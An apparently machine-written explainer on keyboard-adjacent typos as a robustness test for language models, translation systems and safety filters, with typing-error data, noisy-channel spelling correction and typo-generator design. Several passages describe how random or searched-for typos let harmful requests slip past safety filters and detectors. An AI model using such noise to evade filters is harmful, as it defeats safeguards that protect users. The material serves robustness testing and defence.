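# Keyboard-adjacent typos as a robustness test for language models and safety filters

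## What a keyboard-adjacent typo is and what it tests

A keyboard-adjacent typo is a wrong letter whose key touches the key the writer meant to press. For example, someone typing "The noise from the street kept her awake" may produce "The noide from the strert kept her awake", because D is next to S on a QWERTY keyboard and R is next to E. Researchers add errors like these to test questions to find out whether language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it) still answer correctly. They also use them to test safety filters, the classifiers or guard models that label a text as allowed or disallowed before or after the main model handles it. Most test sets contain clean text, but *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typographical errors or grammatical noise.

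Most people will read the mistyped sentence without much trouble. "Noide" is not a word, "noise" is one letter away, and few other words fit a sentence about a street that keeps someone awake. Readers use both the correct letters and the meaning of the sentence, and do worse when one of the two is missing. In *Close or Cloze?*, Moffett and Dhingra (2025) gave five people a spreadsheet of altered words, one per row and without surrounding sentences, and asked for the originals. For the words with typos, the answers were right 56.9% of the time. These typos were a mix of misspellings from the internet and random additions, deletions and rearrangements of letters, so the figure is only a rough guide to adjacent-key errors.

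Reading past errors also takes time. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, had thirty students read sentences in which about 40% of the words had two letters swapped. Swaps inside the word slowed reading from 255 to 227 words a minute. Wrong letters slow reading far more than swapped ones. In a 1975 experiment they cite, reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced those inside a word, and quadrupled when dissimilar letters replaced those at its beginning ("fyoblem" for "problem"). Those texts were much more damaged than a message with one or two slips, and according to a page by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, people quite often fail to notice jumbled letters at all. Still, "a person can read it" is a loose standard, because reading it may take the person extra effort.

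### The four typing errors

Studies of typing classify errors into four types by what happens to the letters. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four types and gives the usual physical cause of each.

| Error | What changes | "noise" becomes | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A wrong letter stands in place of the right one | noide | The finger lands on a neighbouring key |
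| Insertion | An extra letter appears | noisde | The finger presses a neighbouring key along with the right one |
| Deletion | A letter is missing | nose | The writer misses a keypress |
| Transposition | Two neighbouring letters trade places | nosie | The two hands fall out of step |

A keyboard-adjacent typo replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key. "Noipe" is also one replacement away from "noise", but it doesn't qualify because P is at the other end of the keyboard from S, where a finger is unlikely to land by mistake. "Noisde" has an extra letter from a neighbouring key, but it counts as an insertion because the S is still there. The distinction matters because *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) compared typing errors across five language models and found that the four kinds that did the least harm were the ones that left every original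 letter in the text.

The deletion in the table produces another English word. Any of the four types can cause such a real-word error, and adjacent keys cause many of them. For example, "pill" becomes "pull" if the typist hits U instead of I, the key next to it. A spelling checker that looks up one word at a time will miss the error, because only the rest of the sentence can reveal it.

Keyboard-adjacent typo tests assume that each keypress produces one letter. People writing Chinese commonly type the sound of a word in Latin letters and then choose characters from a list, so a slip can produce a wrong character that a neighbouring key doesn't explain. Zhao and colleagues leave Chinese out of their typo generator for that reason, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) treats errors from Japanese input software as a separate subject.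 Zhao and colleagues also model only physical keyboards, although touchscreens and autocorrect produce a different mix of errors.

### Errors that look similar and are not

A phonetic misspelling keeps the sound of a word, as when someone writes "streat" for "street". Writers usually do this because they don't know the spelling or want to disguise the word while keeping it pronounceable. A look-alike substitution keeps the shape, as when someone replaces the Latin letter "o" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. A reader sees no change, but the computer receives a different character. A keyboard-adjacent typo keeps neither sound nor shape. The wrong letter is related to the right one only by its position on the keyboard, which is little help to a reader who isn't thinking about keyboards. That may partly explain why typos were the hardest of the three groups for the people in Moffett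 and Dhingra's test, who recovered 72.3% of the phonetic alterations and 63.2% of the look-alikes.

The cause of a misspelling isn't always clear from the text. "Noize" could be a phonetic spelling or a slip, since Z is next to S on the keyboard. Testers know the cause of errors they generate but have to guess the cause of errors they collect from the internet.

In research on image models, a "typographic attack" means putting written words into a picture to make the model misidentify an object. For instance, when a piece of fruit has a paper label with the name of another object stuck to it, the model names the object on the label. The attack works because the model tends to rely on text inside images. Despite the similar name, it has nothing to do with keyboard typos, and the word on the label is normally spelled correctly.

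### Why one letter can matter to a language model

Most language models don't receive text letter by letter. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and passes the model a number for each. The tokenizer's vocabulary usually comes from merging characters that often appeared side by side in training text, so a common word like "noise" will often be a single token. "Noide" is unlikely to be in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer has to build it from fragments, perhaps "no" and "ide", and the model gets two numbers instead of one. Those numbers don't show that the two strings share four of their five letters. Any ability a model has with spelling has to come from its training text. Screenshots from November 2025 in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) show that this still affected leading models of the time, since superseded, which struggled to count the Rs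 in a misspelled "strawberry".

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much corrupting a text changes its token sequence. At the same rate of corruption, replacing characters changed the sequence four to ten times as much as deleting whole words. Some of that gap arises because the rate is a share of characters in one case and of words in the other. If one character in ten is wrong, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error. But the mechanism that Tao and colleagues describe also applies to a single word. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, whereas a wrong letter can break one familiar token into several unrelated ones.

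Not every typo does this. "Pill" and "pull" are both common words, so mistyping one as the other may only replace one valid token with another, which changes the meaning but leaves no sign of damage. Tokens can also be changed without altering the text, by splitting correctly spelled words at unusual places. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses typos as a comparison for that manipulation, because a typo changes both the visible text and how it is divided into tokens.

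### Natural and synthetic noise

Researchers call errors in text "noise". Natural noise consists of errors people actually made, which researchers collect from keystroke logs, edit histories or texts that volunteers retyped. A program inserts synthetic noise according to a rule. Natural noise has a realistic mix of errors, but the supply is limited, and it rarely appears in the questions a tester wants to use. With a program, testers can add errors to any text, in any amount, and repeat the experiment exactly, but the rule may not match how people type.

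Zhao and colleagues tested their rule in two ways. First, they showed people sentences with typos from either their keyboard-based generator or a cruder program that ignored the layout. English readers judged 10 out of 15 sentences from the keyboard-based generator to look natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 from the cruder program. Second, they inserted error pairs from Wikipedia's edit history into the same test questions. On school mathematics problems with errors in 40% of the words, the small model Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) scored 26.0 with the cruder program's typos, 36.2 with the Wikipedia errors and 42.7 with the keyboard-based typos.

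Zhao and colleagues take the overall comparison as evidence that their generator is realistic. The mathematics results support this less well, because the synthetic typos lowered scores less than the natural errors they were meant to imitate. This may be because the Wikipedia collection also includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, which a slip of the finger would not explain. Either way, a loss measured with synthetic typos should not be treated as the loss real users would see until someone has compared the two.

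### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" causes misunderstanding in this literature because researchers use it in two ways. Some use it for any deliberately damaged input. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) built a Polish test set for safety filters and call its noisy version adversarial, although their program randomly chose the number of alterations in each text (between 1 and 20), their types and their positions. Others, including Tao and colleagues, reserve the word for changes crafted to make a particular model fail. It is clearer to distinguish random typos, which a program picks without looking at the model's answer, from worst-case typos, which a search selects because they harm that answer.

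The gap between the two can be very large. If each letter in a 60-letter message has about five neighbouring keys, a single adjacent-key typo can produce some 300 different strings. Suppose the model fails on three of them. A tester who draws one typo at random will see a failure 1% of the time, while a tester who tries all 300 will always find the failures. Both results are correct, because the first estimates how often an ordinary slip leads to a wrong answer and the second shows that anyone patient enough to search can find a slip that does.

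In practice, the search is usually approximate. At each step, the search in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies the typo that most lowers the probability of the model's original decision. A single typo chosen this way changed the decision of one fine-tuned model, Laya, on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese test items. The same study tested a second model, Jev, only with random noise, so Jev's results don't show whether it would have withstood the search better than Laya and shouldn't be compared with Laya's 27.5%.

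Typos made with hostile intent can still be random rather than selected for their effect on the model. A person who wants to get a forbidden request past a filter can type carelessly and hope it works, which David and colleagues describe as an attack that costs nothing and needs no access to the model. A test with random errors is therefore relevant to deliberate misuse, though it will understate what a determined attacker with many attempts could achieve.

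### What a tester wants to know

The simplest test measures how much typos lower a model's accuracy. The tester gives the model each question twice, clean and mistyped, and compares the answers. Hu and colleagues did this with five modest-sized open models and found that adjacent-key typos lowered accuracy by 3.07 percentage points. In a control that replaced letters with arbitrary ones at the same density, accuracy fell by 3.61 points. The keyboard layout therefore seems to matter only slightly, and most of the harm comes from having a wrong letter at all. Hu and colleagues caution that neither number carries over to the much stronger models now in wide use.

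The second question is why accuracy fell, because a score doesn't identify the cause and different causes need different fixes. The tokenizer may have split a word the model needed. The typo may have produced a different real word and changed the question, in which case the "wrong" answer may be a sensible reply to the new question. Or the model may have understood the question but made a mistake in a long calculation. Separating these explanations takes experiments that vary one thing at a time.

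The third question is whether typos impair a safety filter more than the model it protects. A typo that makes a dangerous request unintelligible to both does little harm, but the request can get through if the filter misses it and the model can still interpret it. Filters may be more vulnerable because they are often smaller or simpler than the models they protect. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern among tools for finding personal data in text. On mistyped items, two conventional detectors scored 0.522 and 0.659 and a language model scored 0.869, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. This was the widest gap of any category in the comparison. However, smaller filters are not always more vulnerable. Among the Polish filters studied by Krasnodębska and colleagues, the mixed noise barely affected a compact classifier trained for Polish, while several larger models performed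 considerably worse.

To answer the question properly, a tester has to give the same mistyped text to the filter and to the model. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested only filters. David and colleagues came closer, with a detector that uses a language model's internal activity to flag malicious messages. They added about three ordinary errors to each message, drawn from adjacent-key typos, punctuation errors and capitalisation errors. The detector then caught 85.4% of malicious messages, down from 97.4%, with the false-alarm rate held at 1%. In a separate check, a language model compared clean and altered messages and judged that the user's intent was intact in 94.6% of the pairs.

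## From typing studies and spelling correction to tests of neural models

Typing teachers knew long before language models existed that slips tend to land on neighbouring keys. In 1928 D. D. Lessenberry published a table of 60,000 typing errors, sorted by the letter the typist intended and the one they struck. Psychologists later filmed typists' hands to find out why such errors happen, and engineers turned error counts into probabilities for use in spelling correctors. In 2017 two researchers used an error model to corrupt text deliberately, and translation systems that handled clean sentences well produced almost nothing usable from the corrupted ones.

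### What typists get wrong

In *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing*, Grudin (1983) reanalysed Lessenberry's table and compiled two more. One covers about 3,300 replacements made by about 70 high-school beginners during a typing exercise. The other covers about 500 made by professional typists who were told to type for speed as they copied magazine articles.

| Where the wrong key was | Lessenberry's students | Beginners | Professionals |
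|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the right key, same row | 43% | 59% | 31% |
| Same column | 15% | 8% | 16% |
| Mirror-image position, other hand (D for K) | 10% | 16% | 4% |

Row and column errors together account for 58% of the replacements in Lessenberry's data, 67% among the beginners and 47% among the professionals. Grudin gives 75% for the beginners elsewhere, presumably because that figure also includes diagonal neighbours.

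These are shares of replacements, though, not of all errors. Replacements made up 75% of the beginners' errors too, so adjacent-key typos were a little over half of all their errors. Among six professionals, replacements made up between 4% and 69% of errors, and the most common mistake was an extra letter, usually because one finger hit two keys at once. A tester who uses only adjacent-key replacements therefore imitates a beginner more than a fast typist.

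Grudin's video recordings show that typists who hit a wrong key have usually moved the wrong finger, rather than missed with the right one. He picked errors in which the right key and the wrong key belong to different fingers, such as "wach" for "each" or "gold" for "golf", and checked which finger had moved. In 22 of 25 errors by professionals and 42 of 44 by beginners, it was the finger that normally types the wrong letter.

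This helps explain why some neighbouring keys are much more likely to be hit by mistake than others. In Lessenberry's data, adjusted for how common each letter is, the median count was 1,521 for same-row neighbours that share a finger, such as R and T. It was 974 for same-row neighbours under different fingers of one hand, 562 for those under different hands, such as T and Y, and between 91 and 232 for diagonal neighbours. In every same-row pair, the more common letter also replaced the rarer one more often than the reverse, even after the adjustment. A program that picks evenly among adjacent keys misses both patterns and produces too many diagonal errors.

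Typing has changed since the typewriter, and newer studies have far larger samples. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) recorded 168,000 volunteers transcribing sentences in an online typing test. They found that "rollover", pressing the next key before releasing the last, was surprisingly common. Rollover gives two keypresses a chance to register in the wrong order, but a noise model that changes one letter at a time leaves it out. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues gave 37,370 volunteers a similar task on phones. The volunteers averaged 36.2 words a minute, with an uncorrected error rate of 2.3%.

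The word "uncorrected" matters because typists notice most of their errors within a letter or two, according to research that Grudin cites. Someone writing a message can fix those errors, so a language model receives only the ones that remain. All of these studies also had people copy someone else's sentences, which gives them little chance to make errors from not knowing how to spell a word. The percentages in the table are good evidence about finger slips but weaker evidence about the mistakes in text that people compose themselves.

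### Guessing the intended word

A spelling corrector has to guess the intended word from the wrong string, without a record of the keypresses. In 1964 Fred Damerau proposed a method for this in *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors*. If a string isn't in the dictionary, the method assumes that it contains at most one of the four typing errors: replacement, insertion, deletion or transposition. It then searches the dictionary for a word that one such error would turn into that string. In a test on garbled text, the method identified the right word for over 95% of errors of these types.

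That figure leaves out words with two or more errors, which the method can't handle by design. The method also can't choose between several dictionary words that are each one error away. For "acress", undoing every possible single error gives up to 343 strings. At least six of them are English words (actress, acres, across, access, caress and cress), and Damerau's rule treats all six as equally good.

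Around 1990, two groups added probabilities to spelling correction. The course slides *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* credit one at IBM, which included Damerau, and one at AT&T Bell Labs. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990) describe the Bell Labs program in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*. They treated typing as sending a message down a noisy line. Noise alters the intended word on its way to the keyboard, and the corrector has to infer that word from what was typed.

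If x is the typed string, the corrector needs the word w with the highest probability given x. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | x) = P(x | w) × P(w) / P(x)

The denominator P(x) is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out doesn't change their order. The best guess is the w that maximises

P(w) × P(x | w)

The prior, P(w), is the probability of the word w before considering the typo, so it is higher for common words. The noise model, P(x | w), is the probability that someone who means w will type x. Keyboard-adjacent typos are one version of this model.

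Kernighan and colleagues estimated both factors from a year of Associated Press newswire, about 44 million words. For the prior, they counted how often each word appeared and added 0.5 to each count, so that a word missing from that year's news would still have a small probability. For the noise model, they built four tables of letter errors, one for each of Damerau's types. The table of replacements, for instance, records how often E appeared where the writer meant O. Dividing that count by the number of Os in the text gives the probability of the error.

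Nobody had marked the errors in the newswire by hand, so the researchers had to build the tables from the program's own corrections. The program first treated all letter errors as equally likely and corrected the words that a standard spelling checker had rejected. The researchers used the letter errors implied by those corrections to update the tables, then ran the program again.

For "acress" the calculation looks like this:

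| Candidate | Error needed | Times in newswire | Probability of the error, per million | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| actress | T missing after C | 1,343 | 117 | 0.157 | 37% |
| acres | extra S after S | 2,879 | 34 | 0.098 | 23% |
| acres | extra S after E | 2,879 | 32 | 0.092 | 21% |
| across | E typed for O | 8,436 | 9.3 | 0.077 | 18% |
| access | R typed for C | 2,280 | 0.2 | under 0.001 | 0% |
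| caress | C and A swapped | 4 | 1.6 | under 0.001 | 0% |
| cress | extra A at the start | 0 | 1.4 | under 0.001 | 0% |

The score is the word count plus a half, multiplied by the probability of the error. For "actress" that is 1,343.5 × 117 / 1,000,000, or 0.157. (The prior should also be divided by 44 million, but that is the same for every row, so it doesn't affect the shares.) Each word's share is its score divided by the total. "Across" is by far the most common word in the list, but its share is smaller than that of "actress" because typing E for O is a much rarer error than dropping the T from "ct". "Access" is also more common than "actress", but its share is close to zero because the newswire had no case of R typed for C. Smoothing, a statistical correction, keeps the probability of that error just above zero.

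"Acres" can become "acress" in two ways, which together give it a probability of 45%, so the program picks it. The intended word was almost certainly "actress", since the newspaper sentence described a "stellar and versatile acress". The program looked at one word at a time, so it couldn't use the rest of the sentence as a human reader would. A follow-up, *Probability scoring for spelling correction* (Church and Gale, 1991), added simple statistics about the surrounding words, which helped only with very careful estimates for word combinations that the training text lacked.

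Most cases were easier than "acress". The spelling checker rejected 14,742 lower-case words in seven months of later newswire. Of these, 47% had exactly one candidate a single error away. Another 27% had none, sometimes because the writer had run two words together ("notcampaigning"), so the one-error assumption left the program with no correction to suggest.

To test the scoring, Kernighan and colleagues took misspelled words with exactly two possible corrections and asked three judges to choose between them, given a line or two of context. In the 329 cases where at least two judges agreed on a correction, the program matched the majority 87% of the time. Its accuracy was 80% with only the noise model, which estimates how likely each letter error is, 75% with only word frequency, and 52% with neither. The judges scored between 96% and 99%, but they had context that the program lacked.

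### A keyboard map in place of counts

A spelling corrector uses P(x | w), the probability of typing x when w was intended, to infer the word from the typo. A typo generator starts with the correct word and uses the same probabilities to draw a misspelling. Anyone with the Bell Labs tables could therefore have generated artificial typos in 1990 in which each letter went wrong as often, and in the same ways, as it did in the newswire.

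Substitution probabilities can also be set from a keyboard map, without any typing data. Suppose a typist gets a letter wrong with probability e, and its key touches k others. Each of those neighbours then gets a probability of e/k, and every other wrong letter gets zero. The replacement table needs 650 separate estimates, one for each ordered pair of different letters, while the map needs only the keyboard layout and a value of e chosen by hand. The map is therefore easy to adapt to another language or layout, but its probabilities are assumed rather than estimated from real typing errors.

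The newswire table and a keyboard map differ considerably. For an intended S, the table has C 39 times, T 37, Y 36, A 35, D 30, Z 21, E 12, X 9 and W 3. A keyboard map would make A, D, E, W, X and Z equally likely and leave out C, T and Y, the three most common in the table. C isn't next to S on the keyboard, but it often has the same sound. In the "acress" example, E and O are far apart on the top row, so the map would rule out "across". If the model allowed only adjacent-key replacements, none of the six words could have become "acress".

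The replacement table of Kernighan and colleagues holds about 4,330 errors, of which only about 25% are between letters whose keys touch. If wrong letters were spread evenly over the alphabet, the figure would be about 17%, so the newswire errors favour neighbouring keys only mildly. A further 40% replace one vowel with another whose key isn't adjacent, and the table's two largest entries are E typed for A (388 times) and A typed for E (342). These vowel errors look like uncertainty about spelling, as in "absorbant" for "absorbent". The 25% isn't all slips of the finger either, since nearly a quarter of it is substitutions between M and N, which sound alike as well as being neighbours.

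The contrast with Grudin's typists is large, but the two sources record different things. His typists copied text, while reporters composed theirs and could remove obvious slips before sending it out. The newswire table also depends on the program's guesses and leaves out any typo that formed another word. A keyboard map is a reasonable model of finger slips, but it poorly represents the full range of errors that remain in finished text.

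### Phones and tweets

Researchers also applied the noise model to text messages and tweets, where many odd spellings are deliberate. Text normalisation means rewriting such messages in standard spelling, for instance turning "c u tmrw" into "see you tomorrow". Han and Baldwin studied the problem for tweets in 2011, and the Workshop on Noisy User-generated Text (W-NUT) held a shared task on it in 2015. Key adjacency helps with the accidental errors in these messages, but not with deliberate abbreviations such as "tmrw".

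It is not settled who first used key adjacency to normalise messages, partly because software for touchscreen keyboards, a neighbouring field, already used a very similar method. This software has to work out which letters a series of taps was meant to produce. Ghosh and Kristensson (2017) explain in *Neural Networks for Text Correction and Completion in Keyboard Decoding* that such programs traditionally combine a model of the keyboard with the prior probability of the text. This is the Bell Labs formula with taps in place of typed letters, and anyone looking for the first use would have to decide whether it counts.

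Ghosh and Kristensson also tried a compromise between collecting errors and inventing them. They argued that artificially injected noise doesn't model a user's typing realistically, but their collection of corrected tweets was too small to train a neural network on its own. So they modelled the distribution of errors in the tweets and used this learned noise model to add errors to a much larger body of film subtitles. Their network then got 90% of words right on the Twitter data and 98% on the subtitles with added errors. The two kinds of text differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason to be careful about treating even learned noise as equivalent to real errors.

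Their examples show why correcting a typo depends on the rest of the sentence. "Yello" should become "hello" in "Say yello to him" (a wrong letter), "yell" in "Don't yello at me" (an extra letter) and "yellow" in "I prefer yello" (a missing letter). In another test sentence, "yew i am playing", W has replaced the S of "yes". Their network did not correct it, probably because "yew" is a word, but a language model combined with a spelling checker did.

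### One wrong letter in every word

All of this work treated typos as something to remove. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested how neural networks handle typos that are left in. They corrupted transcripts of TED talks in German, French and Czech and had three kinds of system translate them into English. They created keyboard noise by replacing one randomly chosen letter in each word with a letter from an adjacent key on the usual keyboard for the language.

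They chose three systems that divide text in different ways. Nematus, a widely used translation toolkit, splits words into subwords using byte-pair encoding, which most language models also use to produce their tokens. The second, char2char, reads and writes single characters. The third, charCNN, keeps words as units but computes each word's representation from its letters. Because the last two have direct access to letters, one might expect them to handle typos well.

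Belinkov and Bisk report the results in BLEU, a score that compares a machine translation with a human one by counting the word sequences they share. First find the fraction of single words in the machine's version that also appear in the human version, then do the same for runs of two, three and four words. If these fractions are p1 to p4, then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

where B is 1 unless the machine's version is shorter than the human one, in which case B falls below 1 as a penalty. Suppose the human translation is "the noise from the street kept her awake" and the machine writes "the sound from the street kept her awake". Seven of the eight words match, along with five of seven pairs, four of six triples and three of five runs of four. The product is 0.25, its fourth root is 0.707, and the score is about 71. A perfectly good synonym has cost 29 points.

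In practice testers add up the matches over a whole test set, and good systems score well below 100 because there are many correct ways to translate a sentence. A score in the thirties can mean a useful translation, and it doesn't mean that a third of the sentences are right. A score near zero means that the output shares almost no longer phrases with the human version. For German the scores were:

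| System | Clean text | Adjacent-key typo in each word | Two inner letters swapped | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus (subwords) | 34.22 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 10.68 |
| char2char (characters) | 29.97 | 2.96 | 5.68 | 12.68 |
| charCNN (words built from characters) | 34.79 | 6.40 | 9.25 | 14.02 |

Keyboard typos lowered Nematus's score by 98%, char2char's by 90% and charCNN's by 82%, so access to letters helped only a little. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that a wrong letter introduces a new character that breaks the patterns a system has learned. Training only on correct spelling doesn't teach a network to connect "noide" with "noise". The comparison between systems is a little unfair because they trained charCNN on TED talks but used versions of the other two that were already trained on other text.

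The columns also don't give a fair ranking of error types, because each type changes a different share of the words. Keyboard noise affects every word, while swaps skip words shorter than four letters. The natural errors came from a list of known misspellings that covered only about 40% of the words in the German test set, so the rest stayed clean. Natural errors may look milder mainly because there were fewer of them.

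Normal text also has far fewer errors than one wrong letter in every word. Church and Gale reported about 500 typos per million words in the Associated Press newswire, or one word in 2,000. Most messages contain more typos than newswire, but few come close to one in every word. The 0.61 shows that a system can fail completely on text that keeps most of its letters, but it can't be used to estimate how much an occasional typo hurts performance. Later generators, including the one by Zhao and colleagues, let the tester set the share of words with errors.

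Belinkov and Bisk also tried running a spelling checker first. They put text with natural errors through Google Translate, with and without Google's own spelling corrections, and accepted the first suggestion each time. For German the score was 38.7 on clean text and 18.6 with errors, and correction raised it to 25.0, recovering about a third of the loss. In French it recovered less than a fifth. In Czech correction lowered the score slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2, because there was often a long list of possible word endings and the first was often wrong. The same problem arose with "acress", but Czech has many more near neighbours for each word.

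### Training on typos

The other remedy was to train the network on text containing errors. Before trying that, Belinkov and Bisk changed the network's design so that it represented each word by the average of its letters' numerical representations, regardless of their order. "Nosie" then looks identical to "noise", and a German system of this type scored 27.53 on scrambled words. But a representation that hides one type of error may offer no protection against another. The same system scored 3.34 on keyboard typos such as "noide", because replacing the S with a D changes the average.

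They then retrained charCNN on damaged text, keeping the number of sentences the same. After training on keyboard typos alone, the German system scored 33.28 on keyboard typos, close to the original system's 34.79 on clean text. It scored 32.87 on clean text, less than two points below the original. For this type of error, the collapse came from the training data rather than a fixed limit of the design.

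On natural errors, the same retrained system scored 13.88, compared with 14.02 for the original, which was trained without typos. Training on thousands of sentences with a typo in every word did not improve its handling of mistakes that people actually made. Scores on natural errors also fell slightly in French, from 17.42 to 16.86, and in Czech, from 10.20 to 10.16. Training on natural errors did not transfer to keyboard typos either. A German system trained that way scored 34.59 on natural errors and only 4.80 on keyboard typos.

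The score of 34.59 calls for caution because the system could learn many of the test misspellings during training. Belinkov and Bisk made the natural noise by replacing words with entries from a fixed list, and the German list covered only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each. The system also lost nine points on clean text, probably because the correct forms of those words had disappeared from its training data. A system trained on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard typos and natural errors did better overall, scoring 29.81 on keyboard typos, 31.60 on natural errors and 31.29 on clean text. Later training methods build on the same approach.

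Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German natural errors by hand to see why keyboard typos prepared the network so badly. They classed 34% as phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", where the misspelling sounds the same, and 32% as missing letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest included wrong verb endings, swapped letters and extra letters. With only 40 examples, either percentage could easily be off by 15 points. But none of their synthetic errors imitated sound or left out letters, so even if the percentages are rough, these two kinds of error explain much of the failure.

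The source of the errors matters just as much. The German list combined corrections from Wikipedia with texts by people learning German, and the Czech one came from essays by non-native speakers. Learners make many mistakes because they don't know a spelling or an ending, and a keyboard map isn't designed to produce those mistakes. The 13.88 result is good evidence that training on finger slips doesn't help with misspellings. Testing whether it helps with real finger slips would require errors collected from people typing words they know how to spell.

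## Building a typo generator from a keyboard layout

A typo generator adds errors to correct text. A basic one needs only a list of neighbouring keys and a source of random numbers. Its author still has to decide which keys count as neighbours, which words to damage, which letter to change, what kind of error to make, how many errors to add and which strings to leave alone. Because of these choices, one test that uses "10% keyboard typos" can damage several times as much text as another.

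### The adjacency map

An adjacency map lists the neighbours of every key. On a physical QWERTY keyboard, each row sits a little to the right of the one above, so S has A and D beside it, W and E above it, and Z and X below it. Replacing one letter of "noise" with a neighbouring letter gives 22 possible misspellings.

| Letter | Keys that touch it | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| N | B, M, H, J | boise, moise, hoise, joise |
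| O | I, P, K, L | niise, npise, nkise, nlise |
| I | U, O, J, K | nouse, noose, nojse, nokse |
| S | A, D, W, E, Z, X | noiae, noide, noiwe, noiee, noize, noixe |
| E | W, R, S, D | noisw, noisr, noiss, noisd |

If the generator could replace one letter of "noise" with any other letter, there would be 5 × 25 = 125 misspellings. The keyboard map excludes 103 of them, including the ordinary words "poise" and "noisy". "Noose" is the only everyday word among the remaining 22.

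Some generators define a neighbour differently. *Simulating Typos with Perl*, an article for programmers, uses only the keys immediately to the left and right, as does MulTypo, a generator by Zhao and colleagues. This rule produces ten misspellings of "noise". Zhao and colleagues chose it because earlier research had found sideways slips to be more common, and because special characters sit in different places on Windows and Mac keyboards. But it leaves out slips within a column, which made up 15% of the replacements in the largest set of typing data that Grudin reanalysed. A program that stores the keyboard as a plain grid and counts diagonals includes too many keys. It gives S eight neighbours, including Q and C, which don't touch S on a real keyboard, and produces 27 misspellings of "noise".

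The map also has to fit the language. Y and Z are swapped on German keyboards, so a slip from S to the row below can turn "noise" into "noiye" but not "noize". nlpaug, a Python library for altering text, has settings for eleven languages, and DaCy, a toolkit for Danish, has a Danish and an English keyboard. An English map suits Danish text poorly because it lacks æ, ø and å, so it can't generate typos that replace those letters with their neighbours or type them by mistake.

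### Which word, which letter, which error

The simplest generators give every word the same chance of an error, but longer words take more keypresses and so give the typist more chances to slip. MulTypo makes a word's chance proportional to the square root of its length. In the sentence "The noise from the street kept her awake", equal chances would give each of the eight words a 12.5% chance of receiving the first typo. The square-root rule gives "street" 15.2% and "her" 10.7%, while a rule proportional to length would give them 18.2% and 9.1%. After each typo, MulTypo halves the weight of the affected word, which spreads the errors out but still allows two in the same word.

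MulTypo never picks the first letter of a word for a typo, because the research that Zhao and colleagues follow found few errors there. The weights of the other letters rise evenly from 0.1 for the second to 0.2 for the last. In "noise", this gives O a 17% chance of being picked, I 22%, S 28% and E 33%. Leaving the first letter intact probably makes the damaged text easier to read, since wrong letters at the beginning of a word slow readers the most.

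MulTypo then picks the type of error, with a 15.25% chance of an insertion and a 28.25% chance each of a replacement, deletion or transposition. Zhao and colleagues based this mix on a study of keystroke logs in which insertions were the least common type. Insertions were the most common type among Grudin's professional typists, so the right mix depends on who is typing.

MulTypo swaps two consecutive letters only if different hands type them. The right hand types N, O and I and the left types S and E, so the only swap it can make inside "noise" is "nosie". It can also swap the last letter of a word with the space after it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' German examples, "der Teile" becomes "de rTeile".

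Only replacements, which make up 28.25% of MulTypo's typos, are keyboard-adjacent typos in the strict sense. At a typo rate of 10% of words, fewer than three words in a hundred contain such a replacement. MulTypo results therefore measure robustness to typing errors in general and provide little evidence about adjacent-key replacements alone.

### How many errors

Researchers state typo rates per character or per word, and the two are easy to confuse. If each letter goes wrong independently with probability p, a word of L letters contains at least one error with probability

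1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 5%, the chance that a word contains at least one typo is 14% for three letters, 23% for five and 40% for ten. The sentence about the noise has 33 letters in eight words. It would have an average of 1.65 wrong letters at a rate of 5% per letter, but 0.4 at a rate of 5% per word with one wrong letter in each affected word. If a paper reports "5% noise" without a unit, the number of wrong letters in a sentence like this one could differ by a factor of about four.

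Programs also apply the same typo rate in different ways. Some give each word an independent chance of a typo. At 10% per word, an eight-word sentence has a 43% chance of getting no typos (0.9^8), while other sentences get two or three. MulTypo instead multiplies the rate by the number of words and rounds the result. At 10%, every eight-word sentence gets exactly one typo (0.8 rounded up), and every four-word sentence gets none (0.4 rounded down). The actual typo rate in a test of short questions can therefore be well above or below the stated one.

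### Strings to protect

Some typos change a question's correct answer. If "17 apples" becomes "18 apples", a model that calculates with 18 has read the question correctly, but the tester will mark it wrong. MulTypo avoids this by not altering digits or number words such as "three" and "hundred". Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the noise slightly less realistic.

The rule covers any word that contains one of the protected strings so, as written, it also protects "money" and "phone" (which contain "one"), "often" ("ten"), "height" ("eight") and "network" ("two"). These are common words, and "money" appears in many of the school mathematics problems that Zhao and colleagues use. Matching whole words would avoid this, as long as the list included every number word.

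Testers also keep typos out of whole parts of a prompt. MulTypo adds typos to the test question but not to the instructions around it, so that a wrong answer doesn't just mean the model misread them. The same reasoning applies to the answer options in multiple-choice tests. The drawback is that real users can make typos anywhere, including in the instructions.

### Three designs compared

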